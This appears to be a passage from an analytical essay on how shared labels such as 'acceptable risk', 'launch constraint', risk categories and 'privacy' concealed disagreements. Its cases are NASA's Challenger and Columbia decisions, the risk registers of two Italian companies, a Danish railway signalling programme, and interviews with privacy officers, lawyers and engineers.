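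Rogers told Lunney that this sounded almost contradictory, since NASA had removed the R because it could not rely on the second seal. Lunney answered that removing it meant only that the backup would not work in every case. Under the worst-case rule, his reading of the label was fair. But he was wrong to take comfort from the ordinary case, which nobody had tested properly. Analysts had studied the fit of the metal parts but ignored how cold stiffens rubber.

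Most problem reports from Thiokol and Marshall still listed the joint as 1R, which helped the belief in a backup survive. The Rogers Commission found that one tracking system still had the old rating on 7 March 1986, more than five weeks after the accident. Marshall's head of quality assurance called this "a sheer quality escape", the agency's term for a failure to catch an avoidable problem. The Columbia board later reversed the order of the ratings, writing that NASA had raised the joint to Criticality 1 and then demoted it to 1R.

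Meanwhile, the joints were getting worse. Hot gas had first eroded an O-ring in flight in 1981. In early 1984 Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most, and a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. Reviewers accepted this margin of about 5% as grounds to keep flying. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found soot behind the first ring in two joints between segments. Thiokol's 18-page briefing for the next flight warned that low temperature made such leaks more likely. Headquarters received only one page on the matter, which left out temperature and called the problem an "acceptable risk" partly because of "redundancy", although NASA had officially stopped counting on that redundancy two years earlier.

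### Three meanings of a launch constraint

In June 1985 engineers took apart a joint at the nozzle end of a booster that had flown in April. The first O-ring had never sealed, and gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches and damaged the second. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint" on later flights.

According to the commission, a launch constraint signals a problem serious enough to justify a decision not to launch. Brian Russell of Thiokol understood it to mean that a launch could not proceed until everyone agreed the problem was under control. Mulloy testified that he had to present the latest data at the readiness review and check that the earlier reasoning still held. He waived the constraint for six flights in a row. Thiokol's witnesses said they had not known about the constraint, although the company's letters cited the record that listed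 it. Marshall did not tell Level II about the constraint, although NASA's rules required it to.

In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problems in its tracking system. Rogers later asked Russell why Thiokol had made the request while Russell's team was still looking for a solution. "Because I was asked to do it," Russell said. Staff marked the problems closed on 23 January, five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy said the closure was an error and was the reason the launch constraint had not come up in Challenger's readiness review.

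### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters predicted overnight temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit, around −5 °C. Thiokol's engineers told Marshall by teleconference that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53 °F (12 °C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Roger Boisjoly, their leading seal specialist, argued that cold rubber would take longer to seal, and that by then the second ring might no longer work. When NASA asked him to quantify the danger, he could not. Someone also pointed out that gas had leaked past a ring on a flight at 75 °F.

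Two Marshall officials interpreted the label in opposite ways when they answered the engineers. Mulloy relied on the Criticality 1 entry, arguing that NASA had already justified flying on a single seal and that the new data did not change that reasoning. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, pointed out that the second ring would be in position to seal if gas got past the first. Hardy said he was "appalled" by parts of Thiokol's analysis, but he would not recommend launching against the company's advice.

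Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they felt nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, who had presented the advice against launching, changed his position. He later told the commission that his team had slipped into trying to prove the motor would fail, when normally they had to show it was ready. Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launch. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

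The programme manager and the head of shuttle flights at headquarters never heard about the argument. Mulloy telephoned Aldrich later that night about rough seas in the booster recovery area but did not mention the O-rings. He thought the matter belonged to Level III, his own level, which had resolved it. No launch rule set a minimum temperature for the joint, so no one needed a waiver.

A comparison of all the earlier flights would have helped the engineers. In the discussions the night before the launch, the managers compared only the flights with heat damage to the O-rings, which showed no clear link with temperature. When the commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on three of the 20 flights with joints at 66 °F or warmer and on all four at 63 °F or below. The joint was at about 31 °F on the morning of the launch. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had made the full comparison,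 although both had the figures.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the commission's report, compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight. They ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. Feynman observed that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose one shuttle. Columbia was the second shuttle lost in 113 missions, a rate of about 1 in 57.

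Estimates of the chance of main engine failure seem to have depended on a person's employer as well as their profession. An independent consultant put the chance at 1 or 2 in 100, and Marshall's engineers put it at 1 in 300. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, said 1 in 10,000, while NASA's management said 1 in 100,000. The two groups of engineers differed by a factor of about 33, while Rocketdyne's engineers differed from management by a factor of only ten.

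Feynman also described how NASA's engine programme kept the word "failure" but changed its definition. The US aviation regulator counted a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. The programme began with a rule based on that practice, but after cracks appeared it moved towards counting only a completely broken blade. By that definition no engine had failed, and cracked blades became a maintenance problem. But the group that checked the shuttle's flight software kept its standards. Its testers treated any error they found late in verification as very serious and traced its source.

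### Foam

The shuttle's external fuel tank was coated in foam, and the original design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris. The tiles that protected the shuttle from heat had to withstand only trivial impacts. Yet debris damaged the shuttle on every flight. After Columbia's first mission, in 1981, NASA replaced more than 300 tiles.

Some of the largest pieces came from the left "bipod ramp", a block of foam where the shuttle was attached to the tank. When a piece broke off in 1983, NASA recorded an in-flight anomaly, then closed it because workers had repaired the tiles, without dealing with the cause. In 1992 another piece caused the largest area of tile damage in the programme's history. One NASA office closed its anomaly by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk", and the office responsible for the tank closed another by saying the foam loss was not a safety issue. Under NASA's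 definitions, the first label meant the threat was tolerable and the second meant there was no threat.

Neither label fitted well, because both required NASA to understand why the foam came off, and it did not. An accepted risk was also supposed to be unlikely to recur, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board estimated that the left ramp shed foam on about 10% of flights. Reviewers in 1993 called other foam losses "in-family", a label that also required understanding but in practice seems to have meant that a problem was familiar.

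The stronger labels sometimes led to engineering changes. In 1997 Columbia returned with 109 marks more than an inch across, and NASA classed the damage as out-of-family. Over the next nine missions, the tank project thinned the foam and made holes in it. The programme closed the anomaly when shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level", about the same as before 1997.

In October 2002 a piece of the ramp measuring 4 by 5 by 12 inches broke off and tore a hole in the foam on a booster. The specialists who examined launch photographs recommended classifying the loss as an in-flight anomaly, as NASA had done for every earlier ramp loss it noticed. A board chaired by the programme manager, Ron Dittemore, instead assigned the tank project an "action", which required it to find the cause, but not before the next launch. The deadline later slipped until after Columbia's flight.

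On 31 October, reviewers discussed the foam before clearing the next mission. The tank project's manager told them that the tank was safe to fly with no added risk, partly on the incorrect grounds that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's safety office put the chance of no further foam loss from the same area at 99%, using a calculation that left out three known losses. The reviewers debated the two labels from 1992, chose "accepted risk" over "not a safety-of-flight issue", and made no changes to the tank. The documents for Columbia's readiness review did not mention the October strike, because the rules required discussion of unresolved anomalies and the strike had been classed only as an action.

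Foam from the same ramp hit Columbia 81.9 seconds into its flight on 16 January 2003, and NASA saw the strike in launch images the next day. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing from orbit. Shuttle managers declined to request them, did not ask the crew to inspect the damage, and eventually dismissed the possibility that hot gas could burn through the wing. After a similar strike in 1988, mission control had immediately asked the crew to inspect their shuttle with the robotic arm's camera, though Columbia did not carry an arm in 2003. The commander in 1988, Robert Gibson, said his shuttle looked as if someone had blasted it with a shotgun. It had lost a tile, and a thick aluminium plate that happened to be underneath may have saved it.

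### A hidden split or a shared mistake?

One reading of Challenger is that the word "acceptable" hid a split between engineers and managers. The teleconference is the strongest evidence for this, and documents from the previous year also support it. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned that a failed joint could mean "loss of human life". In October Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager who worked on the seals, began a report with the word "HELP!" and told colleagues that the company should stop shipping motors. When asked later whether he had voiced this concern, Ebeling said, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

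The sociologist Diane Vaughan came to a different view in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a historical ethnography that uses documents to reconstruct how people worked. She told Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the commission's report had led her to expect managers who knowingly broke the rules. In the archives she instead found that NASA had consistently followed its procedures and that the commission had misunderstood the language NASA's managers used. Engineers examined the joints after each flight and applied fixes that seemed to work, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance", in which departures from a standard become normal within an organisation. On her account, the label "acceptable risk" expressed a mistaken belief that engineers and managers shared.

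The records before 1985 mostly support Vaughan, though Leon Ray's memos are the main exception. The early dispute over the joint was largely between Marshall's engineers and Thiokol's. A Thiokol engineer wrote the case for flying with one seal, and Thiokol's technical staff helped prepare the reviews that accepted erosion. Even Boisjoly told the commission that the second ring's ability to seal in the first 170 milliseconds had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly.

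Boisjoly's July 1985 memo helps reconcile the two accounts. He wrote that the "mistakenly accepted position" had been to keep flying while engineers looked for a solution, and that the failed nozzle joint had changed this. The position had been shared, but by that summer some of the engineers closest to the joint were abandoning it. Senior officials could not see this shift from the reviews. In August, Thiokol and Marshall described the erosion to headquarters in detail but concluded that it was safe to continue flying.

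The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that both engineers and managers had normalised the O-ring damage and the foam strikes. This supports Vaughan less than it seems to, because she took part in the board's investigation and its report uses her concept. But the board found no trail of documents about foam comparable to the one in which the booster engineers recorded their growing worry about the O-rings. The evidence that engineers and managers shared the mistake before launch is therefore stronger for Columbia than for Challenger, and they clearly disagreed only during Columbia's flight.

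The labels also failed in different ways. NASA gave the booster joint the correct criticality rating in 1982, but people kept acting as if the joint had a backup. With the foam, managers weakened the label itself, changing it from "anomaly" to "action". Senior officials who could have stopped Challenger's launch did not know about the engineers' objections, whereas Dittemore and other managers of Columbia's mission had attended the meetings where NASA decided how to classify the foam.

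Boisjoly had no way to get the data he needed on the night before Challenger's launch. Columbia's managers had days to seek pictures of the wing, but they already believed that foam could not seriously damage the shuttle and assumed that nothing could be done if it had. The board later worked out a rescue and repair plan that might have brought the crew home.

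## Two corporate risk registers in Italy

NASA used its labels to decide whether a shuttle could fly. In most large companies, head office uses risk categories for a more routine purpose, to compare reports from departments that know little about each other's work. Enterprise risk management, an approach that spread from the early 2000s, is meant to give managers a single view of all the risks their company faces. Companies usually start with a common list of categories.

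Arena, Arnaboldi and Palermo (2017), in *The dynamics of (dis)integrated risk management*, studied two companies in Italy that tried this, using material they gathered between 2004 and 2011. They gave the companies the pseudonyms Alpha and Omega. Alpha, with about 3,000 employees, produced and sold electricity and gas. Omega, with about 2,500, was the Italian subsidiary of an international electrical engineering group. The researchers interviewed twelve people at each company, some two or three times, and read internal documents. Most interviewees worked in finance, planning, audit or risk, so there is less evidence about engineers.

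### Alpha's 80 categories

Alpha set up a Risk Office of 20 people in 2006. Its Risk Manager rebuilt an earlier catalogue of risks using a framework from COSO, an American committee with roots in the accounting profession. By 2010 the new list had about 80 categories, including political and regulatory risks, industrial partnerships and climatic events. Alpha said on its website that the list provided "a common language" for identifying, assessing, controlling and reporting the company's main risks.

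Alpha had 25 business units and corporate departments. Each had a contact person, called a "focal point", who helped the head of that unit or department fill in the paperwork. The focal points had no professional qualifications in risk management. The Risk Office chose people who already dealt with head office about planning, compliance or health and safety.

Arena and colleagues withhold the details of real risks, but they describe the paperwork in enough detail to work through an invented example. Suppose a unit that generates electricity fears that a new law will cut the price it receives. The contact opens a spreadsheet called a risk sheet, and the unit estimates how likely the law is, how much harm it would do and how far the company has already protected itself. The sheet also has space for the financial, reputational and environmental effects, the causes, the assumptions behind the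 estimates and the risk's owner. The unit then enters a category from the list of 80, in this case legislative and regulatory risk.

The head of the unit then picks its priority risks, usually seven or eight, and plots each as a point on a chart called a risk map. The vertical axis of Alpha's maps showed the "level of risk", which combined likelihood and impact in one score. The horizontal axis showed the "level of control", meaning how much the company had already done about the risk. The Risk Office based this rating mainly on internal audits.

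The Risk Office receives the maps from all 25 units, along with about 200 risk sheets. Its staff filter the sheets by category, find that the unit selling gas is worried about the same law, and combine the two entries. They did this by hand in 2010, and the Risk Manager said it took most of their time. In July, when drafts of the budget and the business plan are ready, the office helps Alpha's three top managers choose the company's priority risks. The law goes on a map attached to the budget if it would soon cost a lot of money, or on a second map attached to the business plan if its effects are slower or harder to price. The second map had 17 risks in 2010. The board approves both maps in November, and the annual report can then mention the law under the heading "external environment".

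The common categories clearly helped head office combine the units' sheets. Two units may describe the same law so differently that nobody at head office would connect their sheets without a shared category. The Risk Manager said that 200 sheets might look like "very different things" at first sight, but filtering them by category showed at once which ones the office might combine. Directors could look at 17 points on a chart, and from 2008 Alpha's annual reports listed its main risks under the same headings.

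The categories also produced statistics about the process. Units reported 114 risks in the first year, then 156, 204 and 202 in the next three. The Risk Manager noted that the total seemed to have settled and that there was a "reasonable turnover", with units closing old risks and adding new ones. These figures show that people were filling in the sheets, but not whether Alpha was any safer.

### Faithful paperwork, other decisions

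Managers in the business units mostly saw the exercise as answering head office's questions. One former contact described choosing colours for the documents, such as light blue for a particular unit, so that top managers would recognise them at a glance. Another manager told the researchers by email that he did not use the process and had nothing to say about it.

A senior manager in strategy and planning complained that the results were obvious, because the first risk on the list concerned something important to the company that was about to expire, and colleagues discussed the second "all day at the coffee machine". Even the Risk Manager called the process an "integrative methodology, but not a managerial tool".

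The complaint that the risks were obvious is weaker than it sounds. A list of priority risks that surprised everyone in the business would probably be wrong, and board members don't hear everything staff discuss at the coffee machine. But if the people who could act on a risk already knew about it, the register gave them no new reason to act. Arena and colleagues don't describe any decision at Alpha that the maps changed.

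There is also little sign that the common categories hid a disagreement at Alpha. The Risk Manager and the sceptical managers largely agreed on what the process could do. Staff filled in the register properly, and the company managed its most serious risks in other ways.

Alpha's list of 80 risks included two kinds that it managed outside the register. A separate process dealt with "energy risks", such as changes in fuel prices and exchange rates. Traders and managers could measure these risks and needed frequent reports on them, whereas Alpha compiled the register once a year, using scores that one business unit director said were based on "sentiment". Individual plants handled "extreme events" through their own safety procedures.

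Arena and colleagues call these residual categories, Star's term for what a classification doesn't cover and people handle outside it. They are odd at Alpha because both had a place on the list. The company had a shared word for extreme events, but the process that used it had no good way to deal with them.

### A 1% chance of losing €100 million

Extreme events dropped out of view because of how Alpha drew its maps. The vertical axis multiplied likelihood by impact, so very different risks could have the same score. Suppose three units report these risks for the coming year:

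| Chance of happening | Loss if it happens | Level of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | €100 million | €1 million |
| 10% | €10 million | €1 million |
| 50% | €2 million | €1 million |

If the company controls all three risks equally well, they occupy the same point on the map. A fourth risk, with a 60% chance of losing €2 million, would score €1.2 million and appear above the risk of losing €100 million. A risk's position matters because, according to one senior manager, only those in the top right-hand quadrant went to the executive committee.

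The score is the average loss a company would have if it could repeat the year many times. That is a sensible figure for an insurer with thousands of similar policies, since good and bad luck largely cancel out. A company with one such plant will lose either nothing or €100 million on it in a year, never the average of €1 million. It may need insurance, reserves or an emergency plan for a €100 million loss, but it can absorb a €2 million loss without any of these.

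A map with separate axes for likelihood and impact would put the first and third risks far apart. Alpha's Risk Manager chose the other design because it left room to show the level of control, which he thought gave readers more information and strengthened the office's links with internal audit. But he told the researchers that "from this map we tend to lose sight of extreme risks".

It was reasonable to leave extreme events to the plants, where people know how the equipment can fail. The design is more of a problem for someone who sees only the map and thinks it shows the company's worst dangers. The Risk Manager would not have made that mistake. It is unclear whether Alpha's directors might have, since Arena and colleagues do not report how the directors read the map.

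### Omega's workshops

Omega's parent company reorganised it in 2003 after a bribery scandal. The parent appointed a new head of accounting and finance, known as the Controller, and a chief risk officer who reported to the Controller. Together they ran a process called Opportunity & Risk Management, which used a few broad headings, such as operations and human resources, to start discussion.

Omega defined risk strictly. A worry counted only if it could make results differ from the forecast and had an explicit cause and explicit effects. "Global competition" therefore did not qualify. Managers had to say where the new competitors might come from, which market they would enter, what advantage they would have and what Omega would lose. For example, they might write that firms from emerging markets could enter the lighting market with lower costs and take some of Omega's share. Two managers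 can agree that global competition is a risk while thinking of different competitors, but they would soon notice the difference if they had to write the detailed version together.

They had regular chances to do so, because each business unit held a workshop at least every quarter, with extra sessions for events such as winning a new client. Members of the Controller's staff, trained by Omega as facilitators, ran the discussions and reviewed the results with the units at least monthly. One manager said that listening to colleagues sometimes made people see a problem differently and think about issues that had not seemed important at first. The workshops' maps showed likelihood and impact separately, and arrows marked the risks that had moved since the last review.

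The discussions also affected the budget. Units were generally expected to include a risk in their profit forecast if its probability exceeded 75%, or 50% if the impact was significant. Facilitators applied the rule flexibly and avoided multiplying probability by impact, which had caused trouble at Alpha. One gave the example of an order worth 100 that Omega had a 30% chance of losing. Omega would either win or lose the order, so the facilitator thought the best and worst outcomes were more useful than an average that would never occur.

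Arena and colleagues did not report observing a workshop, and much of their evidence comes from people who ran the process, but the financial effects they describe are fairly concrete. When the Controller and the chief risk officer found extra revenue, they put it in a central reserve and used it to make up for units that fell short. The reserve mattered to managers because a large part of their incentive pay depended on the parent company's targets. The Controller called the results "nice" surprises for the parent. The chief risk officer also used the maps to challenge the units, since planning sometimes revealed that a unit was "telling a lie" or that not everybody knew about a problem.

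The process therefore revealed some disagreements, but it did so within Omega's finance function, which had its own interests. A reserve that smooths out poor results probably makes it harder for a parent company to see which units are struggling.

### What Omega left out

Omega introduced the process after a bribery scandal, but its guidelines explicitly excluded internal controls and compliance. The definition of a risk would have made bribery hard to discuss anyway. A bribe that wins a contract improves the profit forecast until somebody discovers it, so managers looking for threats to the forecast have little reason to bring it up.

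The parent company later pleaded guilty to breaking anti-corruption laws to win contracts in several countries. Arena and colleagues do not suggest that different workshops at Omega would have prevented this. But because of the scandal, the parent now needed risk management to show outsiders that the group identified its risks and had controls for them, and conversations in workshops left little for outsiders to inspect.

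Omega's new process looked much more like Alpha's. It had a longer list of categories, which an internal presentation called "a common risk language", and a rulebook called the Policy & Control Masterbook used the same headings. Online questionnaires replaced the workshops. The chief risk officer, who now headed a department for risk and internal control, considered this change crucial because the questionnaires left a record of which risks the units had reported and which controls applied to them.

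The Controller moved to a regional job with a staff of two and said in 2011 that they had become "ectoplasms". The only remaining part of the old process was a blank sheet in a monthly report, where managers could explain why their results differed from the forecast. Without workshops or facilitators, the Controller's staff could do little to follow up on what managers wrote. The Controller left the company a few months later.

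Arena and colleagues conclude that any attempt at integrated risk management is likely to undermine itself. If the categories and forms are rigid, managers find them irrelevant and handle important risks elsewhere. If they are flexible, risk management blends into ordinary budgeting and nobody can prove it is happening. Two companies are weak support for so general a claim. Alpha's process was still running when the study ended, and Omega's ended only after a criminal case and a group-wide reorganisation.

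The two aims do conflict, however. Of Carlile's three obstacles, Alpha concentrated on the lack of a common language, while Omega worked on differences of meaning and interest. Omega's managers could settle what a risk meant by talking about it, but an auditor who had not attended the workshop needed a written record in standard categories. The questionnaires provided that record, but the managers lost their main occasion for discussing what they put in it.

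### Risks that never reached the list

A common list is harder to use in a large public project, because several organisations depend on it. In Denmark, the Ministry of Finance was tired of projects running over budget, and in 2006 the Ministry of Transport made formal risk management compulsory for large transport projects. Harty, Themsen and Tryggestad (2014) report in *Risk management and uncertainty in infrastructure projects* that neither ministry knew how to set it up. The ministries first tried it on the Signalling Programme, a €3.2 billion project to replace the signals on Denmark's railways.

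In *Risk Management in large Danish public capital investment programmes*, Themsen (2014) describes several years of observing the programme's risk meetings. In a chapter written with Peter Skærbæk, he explains that about five consultants ran a database of risks. Each entry had to follow a formula: because of a definite cause, an uncertain event may happen, which would affect the programme's objectives. Participants then rated the risk's probability and impact on five-point scales, and a matrix coloured the result green, yellow or red.

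In one meeting, a consultant for one of the subprojects warned that the train companies might not finish their instructions for drivers before the new signals came into use. Drivers would then be unable to read the signals, and all train traffic in Denmark would stop. The project manager added that the companies were unwilling to act and that the programme could not force them. Only the national safety authority could do that, and it had not yet acted. The risk consultant running the database remarked that this was "just stakeholder management". After some discussion, the group recorded that the companies were responsible for the rules and had to finish them before the early deployment of the signals. The risk consultant wrote "Delays and increased costs" in the box for effects.

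The people at the meeting knew the details behind the entry, but a reader of the database would learn only about a possible delay, not that traffic could stop across the country or that the only body able to prevent it was doing nothing. The formula resembled Omega's test, since both required a cause and an effect. Omega's facilitators used the test to get managers to say more about a vague worry, whereas the risk consultant used the database to shorten a detailed one.

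This was still one of the worries that reached the list. Themsen observed participants accept about 440 uncertainties as risks and exclude about 120, roughly one in five of the total. He and Skærbæk call the accepted ones "pure risks" and those the group left out because people disagreed about them "impure risks". The terms describe how people treated a risk, and the same risk can be pure at one time and impure at another.

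Themsen and Skærbæk (2018), in *The Performativity of Risk Management Frameworks and Technologies*, concluded that these exclusions caused a false sense of security about the project's objectives. Disputed risks remained after the group left them out, but the programme's reports no longer counted them. They also found that people could keep adjusting the tools when the framework's predictions failed, which protected the framework itself from criticism. A Copenhagen Business School profile of Themsen names the risk map as one of the tools that can create this false security.

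The reason for the exclusions is more troubling than their number. If a group drops a risk because its members disagree, the list will tend to omit the questions they most need to discuss, and it will make them look more united than they are. The number alone does not show how much danger the programme overlooked. Some proposals may have been trivial, and a consultant who accepted every worry would soon have had an unusable list.

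The organisations also interpreted the accepted risks differently. Themsen found that project managers wanted the process to help them think, so they did not much mind if the risk values rose. The Ministry of Finance and the National Audit Office took rising values as a sign that the programme was less certain to meet its objectives. A manager who did the job well by reporting problems candidly could therefore alarm the ministry.

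Some participants adjusted their ratings with such readers in mind. During one meeting, a senior consultant whispered to Themsen that a risk the group had just marked red was really yellow, but that red would get management's attention. The consultant running the meeting overheard and asked for a new assessment, and the senior consultant smiled and gave one. Like the psychiatrists who fudged diagnostic codes, the senior consultant understood the category and used it to get a result.

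A fixed objective can also keep a risk off the agenda. Harty and colleagues describe a programme of 16 Danish hospital projects, in which a risk manager complained that the construction budget seemed "made of stone". A different technology might save money over the hospital's life, but the project could not get extra money for it, even with a sound calculation to support the request. Each project had to report on its budget, schedule and quality using traffic-light colours. The risk manager thought this system was more about controlling the budget than about the hospital's long-term value.

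### Why the same kind of map can help

Jordan, Jørgensen and Mitterhofer's *Performing risk and the project* (2013) gives a more favourable account of risk maps, based on a project that several organisations managed together. According to Arena and colleagues' summary, the maps' format helped to mediate between the parties' different concerns and align their work. Themsen and Skærbæk's chapter adds that the maps helped scattered participants resolve differing interests and gain confidence in the project as it progressed.

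This conflicts with the Danish findings less than it seems to, because the studies looked at different outcomes. Jordan and colleagues studied how a map helps people work together, while Themsen and Skærbæk followed what happened to worries that people left off the list. One map could have both effects. Engineers, train companies and a ministry might cooperate very well on 440 agreed risks, and their success could make them more confident that nothing important was missing. Trust between partners is useful on a long project, but it is dangerous to believe the list is complete if one proposal in five never reached it.

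Another explanation is that the Signalling Programme and Omega differed in how they treated the risks they left out. On the Signalling Programme, a disputed risk had no entry in the database, so it had no colour or owner to prompt people to discuss it at a later meeting. At Omega, a risk that was too small for the profit forecast stayed in the unit's portfolio, and the facilitator reviewed it with managers the following month. Compliance risks did not get this review, because Omega had excluded them from the start.

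A British project gives this explanation some support. *Riskwork in the construction of Heathrow Terminal 2* (Vine, 2020) studied a £2.5 billion airport terminal whose contracts initially aimed to keep each company within its own responsibilities and to minimise change. Early risk management focused on agreeing "one version of the truth". When risks emerged that the existing reports did not cover, the client changed the reports, measures and meetings, and later brought suppliers into the discussion. Vine argues that this attention to excluded risks kept the project moving, and the terminal opened on time and on budget in June 2014. One successful project cannot rule out other causes, such as experienced contractors or lessons from Terminal 5, which Heathrow had finished six years earlier.

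## "Privacy" among executives, lawyers and engineers

Omega's managers and the Danish consultants had a written test for what counted as a risk, but companies that handle personal data often use the word "privacy" without such a test. Executives, lawyers and engineers all have to act on the word, and two sets of interviews suggest that they understand it differently.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, two scholars of law and information, conducted the first set of interviews. *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011) reports what they heard from chief privacy officers, the executives responsible for how a company treats personal data. Bamberger and Mulligan chose officers whose peers had named them as leaders in the field, and extended the research into a book in 2015.

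Ari Waldman, a law professor, investigated whether the officers' ideas had reached the people who build products. Over 16 months in 2016 and 2017 he interviewed nearly 80 technologists for a wider study, and he also interviewed 14 lawyers at private firms. *Designing Without Privacy* (Waldman, 2018) draws on interviews with 40 of these technologists and lawyers.

### Trust, notice and encryption

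The privacy officers talked about trust. In remarks Waldman reproduces, they described themselves as stewards of their customers' data. They treated the law as a minimum and tried to anticipate what customers would expect. Several thought notice and consent were of limited use, especially once a company held the data and kept finding new things to do with it.

Almost all the lawyers defined privacy as notice and choice, meaning that a company tells people what it will do with their data and they decide whether to use the service. American federal law takes roughly this approach, but only in certain sectors, such as health and finance. One partner said privacy was whatever the law defined it as. Another wrote privacy policies to be read by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, because nobody else read them.

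The engineers were divided. Some, particularly those who led teams, agreed with the lawyers. Nine technologists explicitly equated privacy with encryption, and several others used related terms such as "security". Others had no working definition. Several engineers at major companies said privacy was not a helpful concept, and one at a fitness technology company did not know what the word meant.

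### One advertising feature, three approvals

All three meanings of "privacy" can coexist in one company without anyone noticing a problem. Suppose a free app for runners wants to choose adverts based on the routes users run and the articles they read in the app. The chief privacy officer, an outside lawyer and the engineering team each have a part in approving the plan.

| | What they check | Why they can report that privacy has been handled |
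|---|---|---|
| Chief privacy officer | Whether customers would feel that the company had abused their trust | A company policy tells every team to use data only in ways customers would expect |
| Outside lawyer | Whether the company discloses the tracking and offers a choice | The privacy notice describes the tracking, and users can opt out |
| Engineering team | Whether an outsider could get at the data | The team has encrypted the data, and a test attack failed |

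Suppose a woman recovering from an eating disorder reads the app's articles on the subject. People who read those articles often click on diet products, so the advertising system starts showing her diet pills. The engineers' report is still true because nobody has stolen her data, and so is the lawyer's, because the notice mentions articles. Only the officer's test would clearly have caught the problem, but the officer had already written a general policy and received two favourable reports, and so may never have applied the test to this feature.

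Waldman argues that the engineers' meaning ends up in the product, because they build it. Telling them about the privacy officer's test might not have changed much. A former Facebook technologist told Waldman that people love targeted advertising, since nobody in southern Kentucky wants to see adverts for an artisanal cheese shop in San Francisco. For him, privacy was the choice between relevant and irrelevant adverts. He could sincerely have assured a privacy officer that customers expected tracking.

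### How the meanings stayed apart

The officers had tried to prevent this. They told Bamberger and Mulligan that a privacy chief needed access to the board and that people in the business units had to share responsibility for privacy. Some companies placed trained privacy staff in those units. Some also used checkpoints and privacy impact assessments, which are questions a team answers while designing a product. These are ways of practising "privacy by design", which means building privacy into a technology's specifications instead of adding it later. The term is associated with Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario.

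Many of the engineers Waldman interviewed had never come across such tools. Eleven interviewees remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined their company, one in a five-minute talk and another in a five-minute video.

A company's privacy team could turn into a separate department. Google set one up in 2010 after several privacy failures, and its members were supposed to join design teams. According to former employees, they instead cleared products at the end, as the legal and marketing departments did. One former employee recalled that the team wanted to know whether a product could be hacked, and that a manager said "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". If these accounts are right, Google's privacy team and its engineers shared a meaning of privacy that was much narrower than the one the privacy officers had described.

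Lawyers joined the design process late, if at all. When updating a privacy notice, most outside lawyers asked the client's in-house lawyers or chief technology officer how the company used data, and few spoke to the engineers. One said he needed the chief privacy officer to translate what engineers did into language he could understand. In-house lawyers at technology companies told Waldman they waited for designers to approach them. An engineer who thought of privacy as encryption would have seen no privacy question in a tracking feature with secure storage, and so had no reason to consult a lawyer about it.

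Engineering teams therefore made privacy decisions themselves. Their leaders were usually engineers too, and a former Facebook employee said it was easy to go a year without talking to anyone who wasn't an engineer or programmer. A senior technologist in Silicon Valley recalled making every privacy decision as it came up. He was sure he was officially supposed to consult somebody, but nobody had ever insisted.

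Some engineers did know what their executives wanted. A senior product manager said the company really cared about customers trusting it, "But that wasn't my job." The job was to design something that worked well and that nobody could hack. Waldman reports that this answer summed up the views of six interviewees. Explaining "privacy" to them again would have achieved little, because they understood it but thought it was somebody else's responsibility. A programmer who had worked at start-ups said privacy was one of a thousand things to do and wasn't essential to the company's success, so it didn't get done.

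A few companies did better. At a large financial services firm, engineers worked in teams with a product manager, a risk and security expert and a colleague from finance. The finance colleague told the engineers how quickly people like him used the product and how cluttered their desks were, and they changed the design. Waldman thinks a privacy specialist could influence a team in the same way, although this team did not have one.

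At one large technology company, executives took privacy seriously, and engineers recognised privacy problems and described delaying or cancelling launches that fell short of the company's standards. Waldman also found that engineers could explain more specifically how they protected privacy if a regulator had once imposed a demanding order on their employer. An order alone did not ensure this, since the FTC had imposed orders on both Google and Facebook.

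### Testing the comparison

Neither study matched officers, lawyers and engineers from the same company, although the interviews can give that impression. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed the most admired people in the profession. Waldman interviewed technologists several years later, at companies ranging from Google to start-ups. The admired officers may have had engineers who shared their views, and Waldman's engineers may have worked under less effective officers. The two groups also had different incentives. A chief privacy officer is likely to describe the ideals of the job, whereas an engineer promised anonymity can describe what went wrong.

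Mulligan said that her later research with Bamberger in five countries also included engineers and lawyers (*Bamberger, Mulligan talk 'Privacy on the Ground'*, published by the IAPP, the privacy profession's main association). Waldman compares his interviewees only with the officers.

The choice of lawyers probably exaggerates the contrast. The 14 lawyers worked for outside firms and drafted privacy notices as part of their work, so they were likely to talk about notice. Waldman mostly left companies' own lawyers out of this stage of the research, partly because Bamberger and Mulligan had already interviewed some. An in-house lawyer who attends product meetings every week might well have a broader view of privacy.

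Waldman found about a third of his interviewees through personal referrals, and others at conferences and through a network for LGBTQ technologists. People tend to recommend others like themselves, so nine technologists who equate privacy with encryption may hold fewer than nine independent opinions. Waldman warns that the results do not describe all technologists or lawyers.

Waldman also points to badly designed products, but they are poor evidence of what anyone meant by privacy. The first version of Pokémon Go, for example, took full access to the Google accounts that players used to sign in. The developers called this an error. It may have been careless, but a team with a very broad idea of privacy could have made the same mistake.

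A 2018 study by Hadar and colleagues supports part of Waldman's account. *We Wanted to Do Better Than the Law* (Yao, Cheng and Guo, 2026) summarises its finding that software developers talked about privacy in the language of security, which narrowed their view of privacy to outside threats. The finding that many engineers equate privacy with security therefore looks fairly solid.

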